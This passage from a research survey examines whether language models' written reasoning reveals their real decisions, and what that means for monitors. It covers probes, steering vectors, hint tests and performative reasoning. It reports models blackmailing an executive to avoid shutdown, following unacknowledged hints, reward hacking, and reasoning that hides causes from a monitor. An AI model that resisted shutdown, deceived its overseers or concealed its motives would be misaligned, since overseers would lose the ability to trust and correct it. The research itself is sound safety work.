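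Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought often rationalises the steered decision. It would mislead anyone who took it as the full explanation, since it never mentions the steering vector. But the test makes made-up justifications likely, because every induced call came from a case where the model had originally declined to use a tool. For example, if the only tool sets the volume, the model can't honestly justify using it to play a song. The experiment also does not show whether the model settled on the call and then found a reason, or whether the vector produced a bad reason that led to the call.

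### Knowing that a tool is needed and calling it

A model's activations can show that it needs a tool without showing that it will use one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 18 environments. Its arithmetic tasks range from 235 × 48 to calculations in the trillions, and its factual questions range from the capital of France to facts about invented people. They made each model answer without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They trained a probe to predict this label from the activations at the last token of the prompt. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

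The models often did not act accordingly. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models could solve without a tool. Instructing it to reason first about whether it needed a tool cut its accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it said it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. Sun and colleagues got better results when they used the probe's prediction to begin the model's response with a sentence instructing it either to use a tool or to answer directly. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

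The probe therefore measured a fact about the task and the model's ability, and the model's choice could go against it. A monitor that treated the signal as the agent's decision would have been wrong on many of the easy tasks. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) found a similar gap between probe output and model behavior in Qwen3-32B working as a customer-service agent. Their probe identified which earlier tool results supplied the inputs for later calls, with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.792 from the order of the calls alone. Replacing the relevant activations changed the output of a probe later in the model, but the model still called the same tool.

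### A vector that switches tool calls on and off

The best evidence that a model can decide whether to call a tool before it writes its first word comes from *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly of Qwen3-8B. The researchers built pairs of coding prompts that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers kept 500 pairs in which the verb made this difference. They switched reasoning off, so the model's first token showed which option it had chosen.

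Gong and colleagues copied activations from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt, one layer and position at a time. In the early layers, the activations that mattered were at the verb. By layer 24, the ones that mattered were at the last token of the prompt, and copying only those made the model call a tool in every held-out pair. The researchers also computed a vector from the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt. Adding it once at the same position induced every missing call, and subtracting it prevented every call.

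Gong and colleagues intervened at one position, before any output, with a shift no larger than the average natural difference. Their experiment locates the effect much more precisely than the steering by Esakkiraja and colleagues. The same direction, rescaled, also controlled every call in tests with web search, database queries and email, while a random vector of equal size changed none.

The vector had less consistent effects in real runs. Gong and colleagues tested it in customer-service conversations with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting it prevented 36.7% of the tool calls, and adding it induced a call in 70.0% of the turns that would otherwise have been text. A random vector did so in 1.5% and 0% of cases, respectively. The vector clearly still matters in these conversations, but most of the calls happened even after it was subtracted. The perfect scores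 came from short prompts that the researchers had selected because one word decided the outcome.

The harness's instructions also strongly affected whether the model called a tool. For a neutrally worded request, the average probability of a tool call was 0.85, and a verb such as "discuss" lowered it to 0.004. When the harness supplied only the template for formatting tool calls, the model called a tool almost every time, whatever verb the request used. Adding the tool descriptions made the model sensitive to the wording again. A tendency to call tools may therefore come from a few lines of formatting that neither the user nor the model wrote.

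Switching off reasoning also limits what the study can show about reasoning models. The model had to reveal its choice in the first token, so it could not choose later. The result establishes that one forward pass is enough to choose between calling a tool and answering. A model that reasons first may still change that choice while writing its reasoning.

### From tool calls to harmful actions

The prompt often shows whether a request needs a tool. Some When2Call examples contain no tools, and the unanswerable BFCL requests match none of the available tools. A person could often predict the response from the prompt alone, and a probe could often predict it after learning only to recognise a mismatch between request and tools. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence of an early choice than they first appear. Harmful actions add another difficulty, because the prompt usually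 gives no good reason to take them.

Before the first token, any probe can read at most the probability of a choice, because the context fully determines the activations at that point, apart from small rounding differences. If the purchasing agent starts ten times from the same context and orders from Northgate in six of those runs, its activations before it writes are the same in all ten. No probe could tell the six runs from the other four, because the runs diverge only when the model samples its words.

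Suppose an agent sometimes deletes records that its user told it to keep. To show that it chooses to delete them before it reasons, researchers would have to resample it from just before the first reasoning token. If it deleted the records in 99 of 100 continuations, the context would have almost entirely determined the choice, but if it deleted them in 60, the reasoning would still have decided many of the cases. A probe would then have to predict the deletion rate across different contexts better than a capable model that reads only the prompt.

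Researchers would also need to intervene on the activations. The most convincing test would follow Gong and colleagues by changing the activations once, before any output and by no more than they naturally vary, then checking that the agent deletes less often but still does its other work. A random change of the same size should have no such effect. Researchers would also have to run the test in long conversations with many tools, where the tool-call vector controlled far fewer choices than in short prompts. Probes used to monitor for unsafe actions can work without this evidence because they only need to predict the action.

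A monitor that reads the chain of thought could still stop an agent that made its choice early, if the agent went on to write that it was going to delete the records. To prove that the monitor can miss an early choice, the researchers would have to show that the written reasoning looked harmless to the monitor even though the deletion was already close to certain.

How far the tool-call results apply to harmful actions also depends on how much planning the harm requires. Deleting a file or paying an invoice takes one call, and a harmful call may need no more computation than a harmless one. Subramani guesses that a model would need at most about three linked steps of reasoning to deliberately underperform on a test in a simple way, but more to do so undetected while people used many techniques to catch it. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe harms to require extended reasoning,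 particularly where a model has to plan ahead and avoid detection, but they leave open whether this holds in general.

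## Choices that settle partway through the written reasoning

A model can favour an action before it starts writing and still drop that action while reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid of text characters. At each step the model saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves. It then reasoned and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers traced 1,276 of these decisions by making the model answer at many points in each chain of thought.

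### When the move settles and when the text names it

In the median decision, the model's preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. The preference switched 6.0 times on average before settling, so an early preference was a poor guide to the final move. The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Preferences also settled proportionally later in longer reasoning, with a median of 32% of the way through for the shortest quarter of the reasoning chains and 60% for the longest quarter.

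The researchers then looked for the sentence that stated the choice, which they defined as the first concluding sentence that named the eventual move, provided that no later sentence named a different one. They found one in 753 decisions. In all but one of these, the forced answer had stabilised before that sentence, with a median lead of 523 tokens. The median chain of thought was 1,480 tokens long.

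This definition places the declaration late, because it doesn't count a conclusion such as "go up" if the model then compares another route. The model had also usually begun discussing possible moves by the time its preference settled, and only 37% of decisions settled before the text mentioned any. A reader would therefore often have seen the options under discussion, but not that the model had already settled on one.

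### The belief-action gap

A bad move can come from a wrong picture of the grid or from a poor choice given the right picture. To separate the two, the researchers trained probes to estimate from the activations where the model was, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from the model's moves how much it seemed to value each possible state, written g. The belief-action gap is

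R = max over a′ of E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after a)]

Here a is the move the model made, a′ ranges over all four moves, and E is the average over the states that are possible according to the probes. In a constructed example, going up has an expected value of 3.95, but the model goes right, which has an expected value of 2.47, so R is 1.48. When R is zero, the model made the best move by its own estimated beliefs and values.

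Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap (R) was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so its moves became more consistent with the estimated beliefs. But the fall in R is hard to interpret because the probes also identified the exact position less often after reasoning (13.1% of cases, down from 34.8%). When the estimate of the position is vague, the expected values of the four moves are closer together, which can shrink the gap by itself. The inferred values also predicted only 45.2% of the moves after reasoning.

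The researchers got clearer evidence by asking the model six factual questions about the grid throughout its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the six answers switching between right and wrong. In three other cases, the model walked into a wall it had correctly reported when asked. A monitor that checked only the facts in the reasoning could have missed these errors.

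### Changing the text and changing the activations

To test whether the text influences the move, the researchers combined the grid from one decision with the opening of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. In 396 such pairs, the forced answer usually followed the borrowed reasoning. The move from the reasoning's original decision received an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, while the move from the grid's received at most 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the borrowed reasoning changed the answer in only 5.8% of cases.

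The edits to activations described earlier had much less effect than the borrowed text, but the comparison is uneven because the edits covered at most twelve tokens and the text was usually far longer.

All these tests forced the model to answer immediately, and Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that this can greatly affect the results. At 90 points where a small DeepSeek-R1 model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem, they inserted a sentence that claimed an error and gave a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right in only 32.2% of cases. When it could continue reasoning, it was right in 93.6%, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

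The borrowed reasoning in the grid world might likewise have lost its influence if the model had continued. Recovery may be easier in a mathematics problem, though, because the model can recalculate the answer. A purchasing agent choosing between two acceptable suppliers has no calculation that would lead it back to its first choice.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is known

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied what they call performative reasoning, in which a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve.

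At each point in the reasoning, Boppana and colleagues predicted the model's final answer in three ways. A probe read the activations, a forced answer came from the model itself, and a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the question and the reasoning so far. They told the monitor not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" if the text did not clearly favour an option. They then measured how quickly the accuracy of each method rose over the course of the reasoning:

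performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

They computed the same rate with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

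The rate is high when the probe is accurate from the start and the monitor catches up later, and close to zero when both improve together, so a rate of 0.417 does not mean that 41.7% of the text was performative. On the easier questions, the probe could read R1's answer long before the text revealed it, while on the harder ones the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it.

Part of the gap on MMLU arises because the monitor sometimes answers "N/A" instead of making a prediction, and every "N/A" counts against its accuracy. A monitor allowed to use its own knowledge would often have predicted R1's answer from the question alone.

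Ordinary linear probes, which read the activations at one token at a time, failed at this task. They averaged 31.85% accuracy on R1's MMLU answers, compared with about 28% for guessing. The model apparently does not keep its answer available at every token. Boppana and colleagues therefore used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each earlier token and combine information from all of them. These reached 87.98% accuracy. An attention probe trained on random labels stayed at 28.24%, so the successful probes were not working out the answers themselves. Esakkiraja and colleagues were able to predict tool calls with linear probes, probably because they trained a separate probe for each fixed position in the text.

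### What backtracking indicates

Two of R1's responses show the difference between performative and genuine reasoning. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, even though the probe had given its final answer a probability above 90% from the first step. When asked about the output of a line of Python 3, it first favoured the answer that is correct in Python 2. At step 38 it identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

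The second response contains real backtracking, and Boppana and colleagues checked whether backtracking usually indicates uncertainty. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses contained 0.020 reversals, realisations or reconsiderations per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Over 50 steps, that is one compared with about two.

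Boppana and colleagues conclude that these moments reflect genuine uncertainty. The figures support this only as a tendency, since the model still reconsidered in writing at nearly half the usual rate when the probe indicated confidence throughout. The timing also varied. R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction on MMLU but not on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the order appeared to reverse. The results also changed with the length of the window the researchers searched for a match.

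A single "wait" in the written reasoning is weak evidence that the model is still deciding. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opening with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the model had settled on its answer as before. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimated that more than 30% of the reasoning steps of Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, had almost no causal effect on its answers to mathematics problems.

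### Before and after the commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues forced models to give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise in the model's confidence. They tested three open models on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to one of the mathematics sets, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence often jumped within one sentence. The boundary came after 13–23% of the text in gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b.

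Before the boundary, the models often held another answer with some confidence and then abandoned it. Solutions by gpt-oss-20b that contained such an intermediate answer were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final one. After the boundary, the models mostly rechecked and restated, and the forced answer rarely changed.

Scalena and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems, either before or after the boundary. When they changed numbers before the boundary and discarded the later text, 61% of the answers stayed the same. When they changed only numbers after it, 95% did. But the second test made the later text look less important, because the model still had the intact earlier text, which was enough to produce the answer. When they changed half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, so the later text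 could still mislead the model.

The researchers also trained attention probes to detect when a model had reached its final answer, and used them to stop the reasoning early. On mathematics problems, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first signal preserved 89% of its full accuracy and used 39% fewer reasoning tokens. Waiting for five signals in a row preserved 98% and used 26% fewer. Stopping early worked less well on the logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% and token use fell by only 6%, probably because the probe sometimes fired before the answer had settled.

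### Easy and hard questions

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the boundary's position depends mainly on the model family, while Boppana and colleagues emphasise task difficulty. One reason for the disagreement is that Scalena and colleagues excluded questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which are the easiest and the most likely to produce performative text. Scalena and colleagues measure how much text follows the choice, whereas Boppana and colleagues measure how far a reader of the text lags behind the model.

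R1 can write a lot after making a choice even when the lag is small. Even on the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond, Boppana and colleagues could stop its reasoning once the probe was 80% confident, saving half the tokens and preserving 97% of the accuracy. By that point, a reader could usually tell what the answer was.

The evidence suggests that models make their choice before the written reasoning reaches it on easy questions, but that the reasoning helps determine the choice on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues studied chains of thought that ran past 2,048 tokens and found that the accuracy of forced answers rose over the next 2,048 tokens, by 8.5 percentage points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 20.0 points in a 7-billion-parameter one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports an experiment in which reasoning from one training stage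 of Olmo-3-7B was given to the other stages. Reasoning from the final stage improved addition in all of them, so the text itself was useful.

How easy a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models in the R1 family tended to have readable answers to the same MMLU questions earlier in their reasoning. As models become able to solve more problems without written reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra already can, more of the reasoning they do write will probably come after the choice.

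However, even on a hard question, a model can guess the answer first and then argue for its guess. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that after ordinary reinforcement learning, models committed early more often on harder arithmetic puzzles. They attribute this to the models rarely producing reasoning that built up gradually on such puzzles, which left the training with little of it to reward. On commonsense questions, responses that committed early also contained more logical flaws, averaging 0.47 compared with 0.17 in the others.

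### Waiting for the model to state its intent

A monitor that waits for an explicit statement would have detected the typical grid-world choice 523 tokens after it settled. That figure covers only the 59% of decisions in which the researchers could identify such a statement. The delay was much shorter when the answer was short. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B wrote a few lines before giving a yes-or-no verdict, and its preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict was readable.

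If the purchasing agent's choice appears late in its written reasoning, the monitor can still block the action, but there is no time to restore the two-supplier rule while the agent is weighing its options. The monitor gets no warning if the choice never appears in the reasoning, and even when it does, the reasoning may omit what caused it.

Checking earlier can cause false alarms. In the grid world, a monitor that raised an alarm at the first bad preference would have flagged many moves that the model later abandoned. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that its preference would switch at least once more. Activations may provide an earlier signal. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that, in models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, activation patterns associated with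 this behaviour often appeared early in the reasoning and persisted.

### From multiple-choice questions to agents

The grid world is closer to an agent's work than MMLU is, but every decision had four options and the model had no memory of earlier steps. Most agents choose among many tools and also write the arguments for each call. The purchasing agent might settle on Northgate in its second sentence, on the chair halfway through and on the delivery date at the end. The step would then have no single commitment point. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents, and they warn that the boundary may look different in agents or not exist.

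*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) provides some direct evidence from tool use, in 68 multi-step agent runs by a small DeepSeek-R1 model. The study's probe classified an average of 52.7% of the planning blocks in a run as written after the model could already give the correct tool call. The same model's rate on MMLU-Redux was only 1.6%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because those responses were scored as a whole rather than block by block. The tool-use result suggests that agents also keep planning after they have settled on a call, although the probe's labels depend on there being one correct call to recover.

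An agent can also reread its own reasoning. Scalena and colleagues note that text written after a choice could matter in later turns, although on a multiple-choice question it has no further use once the model answers. Suppose the purchasing agent settles on Northgate and then writes that the other suppliers are not worth checking. That sentence comes too late to affect the current step, but if the harness keeps it in the context, it may discourage the agent from searching again at the next step.

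## Stated reasons that do not drive the action, and causes that go unstated

Suppose the purchasing agent writes that it chose Northgate for its quick delivery. That sentence could mislead a monitor in two ways. The agent may have been going to order from Northgate even if delivery had been slower. Or it may have been influenced by something it never mentions, such as Northgate's place at the top of the supplier list. Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful when it omits or misstates what caused the answer or action.

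Each failure needs its own test. Researchers check a stated reason by removing it from the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes. They look for an unstated cause by changing something in the context, such as the order of the suppliers, and seeing whether the action changes with no mention of that factor in the reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into four requirements. The written steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them and not on some hidden factor, and the account must include every important cause. The fourth requirement, sound reasoning, is less closely tied to faithfulness, because a model can accurately report a bad argument. None of the four requires a model to write down every internal computation.

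### Experiments from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter on new questions and wrote detailed arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depended on its stated reasoning. They cut off the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model after each sentence and made it answer. On three sets of science questions, most of which the model could answer without reasoning, the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. They also inserted mistakes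 into the reasoning and let the model continue. Ranking the tasks by how much the answers depended on the reasoning gave almost the same order in both tests.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, so this model was not using the extra text for hidden computation. The result does not extend to some newer models, since filler improves the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

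In 2025, Anthropic's researchers put a hint suggesting an answer into the prompt and looked at cases in which the model switched to that answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Barez and colleagues describe a Claude model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had got the 0.8 by working backwards from the hint.

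### Hint tests on newer models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more:

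| Hint in the prompt | Share of switched answers in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

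Models most often acknowledged the hints that involved breaking rules, which helps a monitor looking for misconduct. They were least likely to acknowledge hints presented as their own earlier answers, which matters for monitoring agents because an agent's context is full of its own earlier output.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that changed its answer, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the newer judge accepted more responses as acknowledgements. Using a different classifier raised the average for all 12 models from 69.7% to 82.6%.

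The choice of judge also mattered when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the evaluation on thirty models using an automated research system under human direction. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on…* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rated R1's reasoning as far more faithful than Claude 3 Opus did on the same transcripts. The older judge's figure was close to the 2025 figure, so much of the apparent improvement in R1 may come from the change of judge.

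Anthropic had written in several 2025 system cards that its newer models used hints too rarely for these tests to work. In the rerun, every Claude model still followed some hints, though the newer ones did so less often than those in the original study. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But the researchers could read only summaries of these models' reasoning, and the summarising model may have left out some mentions of the hints.

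All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap came from questions the model could answer correctly on a second attempt without any hint, and removing them reduced the gap to 19 points.

A person who reads only the agent's final message learns even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

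Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" It also found cases in which the reasoning contained no false statements but left out so much that a reader could not have predicted the action.

### Causes that arrive through a tool

Agents get much of their information from tool results, but most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, compared the two placements. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either a direct summary or raw material such as emails,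 and it appeared with identical wording in either the user's message or a tool result.

They measured how often an answer followed the user's preference although the reasoning never stated a decision to do so:

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference, and the decision to follow it appears in the reasoning for 40% of those, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A mention of the preference alone does not count as stating the decision.

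Unstated adoption was higher for tool results in all 15 models, by 0.03 to 0.21. It was also usually higher for raw material than for summaries. This suggests that the purchasing agent would be more likely to leave a manager's preference for Northgate unmentioned if it picked up that preference from old emails than if the manager stated it in the request.

Some of these answers may have matched the preference by chance. Each question had two predefined sides, and between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on the condition, with the lowest rate for raw material in tool results. If evidence from a tool influences a model less, more of the matches are coincidences, with no influence to mention in the reasoning. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions on which the model had not taken a firm position without the evidence, but they did not establish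 what caused each answer.

Instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the disclosure gap between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

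### The stated motive for blackmail

Some written reasoning clearly drives an agent's actions. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to move files while leaving locked ones alone. The researchers took histories in which a file was locked and inserted reasoning the model had written for a history in which the same file was unlocked. The model then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. But this reasoning worked out a fact the model needed for the action, which a statement of motive may not do.

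Macar and colleagues tested stated motives in a well-known blackmail scenario. The model plays Alex, an email agent at a consulting firm. The session starts at 4:53 pm, and Alex's inbox shows that the firm will wipe Alex at 5 pm, that only Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, can stop this, and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Their reasoning often contains sentences such as "My primary goal is survival," which makes self-preservation look like the motive for the blackmail.

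The researchers collected, from each of four models, 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. The models were a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. The researchers sorted the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning, or expressing a wish to survive. Then they had the model continue 100 times from each sentence.

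Because models sometimes restate a removed idea, Macar and colleagues also measured each sentence's resilience. They removed the sentence, let the model continue, and searched the new text for the sentence closest in meaning. If that sentence was similar enough to the original, they removed it too and let the model continue from there. Resilience is the number of times the model restated the idea before it stopped doing so.

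They also used a stricter version of the importance score described earlier, which counts only continuations in which the idea never returns:

importance++(S) = D(outcomes when the idea in S never appears ‖ outcomes with S)

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The outcomes fall into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Sentences about survival had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was roughly 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a change of only two to four percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome with even odds. Planning sentences, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair, scored higher. The ordinary importance score had shown little difference between the categories because it included continuations in which the model restated the sentence's idea. Inserting survival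 sentences into the reasoning also had almost no effect, even when the model had generated them at that point.

The high score for planning is less surprising than the low score for survival. A model that never writes anything resembling a plan to threaten Johnson is unlikely to threaten him, so removing the idea of the plan nearly removes the blackmail. If only the stated wish to survive is removed, the model can still blackmail him for another reason.

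Macar and colleagues conclude that the survival sentences work more like rationalisations than causes. This evidence is only about the sentences, and the model could still have a tendency to protect itself without writing it down. The prompt tells Alex to consider what the situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and that instruction stays in the context whatever the researchers remove from the reasoning. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether self-preservation played a part.

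### How a hidden hint influences the reasoning

An unmentioned hint could change the answer directly, while the model writes reasoning unrelated to its choice. It could also change the reasoning, which then leads to a different answer. Macar and colleagues separated these possibilities by taking reasoning written in response to a prompt with a hint and inserting it into a prompt without one. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam set.

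1. They asked each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with one, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The hinted answer was always wrong. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points.
2. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.
3. They copied its first sentence into a prompt that contained the question without the hint. The model continued from there 100 times, and they counted how often it gave the hinted answer.
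4. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

The new prompt omitted the hint, so the hint could affect the answer only through the copied text. As the researchers copied more sentences, the share of hinted answers rose, usually gradually and without a large jump at any one sentence. The hint had therefore biased the reasoning itself, subtly enough that a model without the hint did not immediately correct the bias.

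Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. A model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the hint biases them in one direction. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. They also point out that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which would be odd if the model simply adopted the hinted answer and wrote a cover story.

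The rising curve alone doesn't show how much of the bias came from the hint. Every chain of thought in the test ended in the wrong answer, so its later sentences would tend to favour that answer. Reasoning that reached the same answer without a hint might produce a similar curve, but the researchers did not report that comparison. The difference in how often the model wrote "Wait" is more direct evidence that the hint changed the reasoning.

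If the bias does build up this way, a monitor has no single false sentence to find. The purchasing agent might describe Northgate's delivery dates in detail, skip a complaint about its chairs and never stop to reconsider. Every sentence it writes could be true even though its choice started with the order of the list.

### A name on a résumé

In a more realistic case from the same study, the unstated cause is a job applicant's name. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The researchers selected eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, with an average of 46.3% in favour of an interview. They changed only the name on each résumé, using names typical of Black or white women or men.

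They generated 500 chains of thought for each résumé and name, grouped sentences with similar meanings, and measured how much each group changed the chance of an interview. On one résumé, the sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance by 7.5 percentage points, apparently because it made clear that the decision was about an interview and not yet a hire. On another, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance by 5.9 points.

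The name changed how often the model wrote such sentences. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often for Black women than for white men, though the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate analysis, differences in the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, but the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

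So most of the bias may pass through text that a monitor can read, but reading the model's reasoning about one application wouldn't reveal it, because whether a candidate is too senior is a legitimate question and the model almost never mentions race or gender. To detect the bias, someone has to run the same résumé many times under different names and compare how often each argument appears.

### Useful evidence without a complete account

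In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that a monitor needs only enough evidence to flag an agent's behaviour, not a full explanation of it. METR proposed treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad, which is most informative when the model needs it to do the task.

METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, giving each model mathematics problems that it had failed ten times in a row. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. Each prompt contained one of 131 clues. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a line of text and adding 4,002. METR also measured whether the model could solve each clue without written reasoning.

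It then applied a strict standard of faithfulness, which requires the model to acknowledge that it used a clue, and a relaxed one, which also accepts reasoning that shows every major step in working out the clue. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning fails the strict standard because it credits an invented dream instead of the clue, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows both steps of the calculation.

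In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not solve without reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. It also used another model, o3, as a detector, giving it the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the prompt with the clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It also caught about 99% when the clue required no reasoning.

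These detection rates are probably higher than a monitor would achieve in practice. The prompt pushed the models hard to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. The clue-using runs also involved problems the model couldn't solve, whereas the comparison runs involved problems it sometimes could. METR acknowledges this difference, which may have let the detector rely partly on signs that the model was struggling.

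The argument depends on separating faithfulness from monitorability. Reasoning is faithful if it gives the real causes of an action. Monitorability is how well a particular monitor can predict a particular property of the agent's behaviour from what it reads. The dream example is unfaithful, but a monitor could easily tell from it that the model had not solved the original problem. Faithful reasoning can also be hard to monitor. If the purchasing agent accurately writes that it chose Northgate because the chair fits the budget, a monitor that has never seen the two-supplier rule has no basis for flagging the choice.

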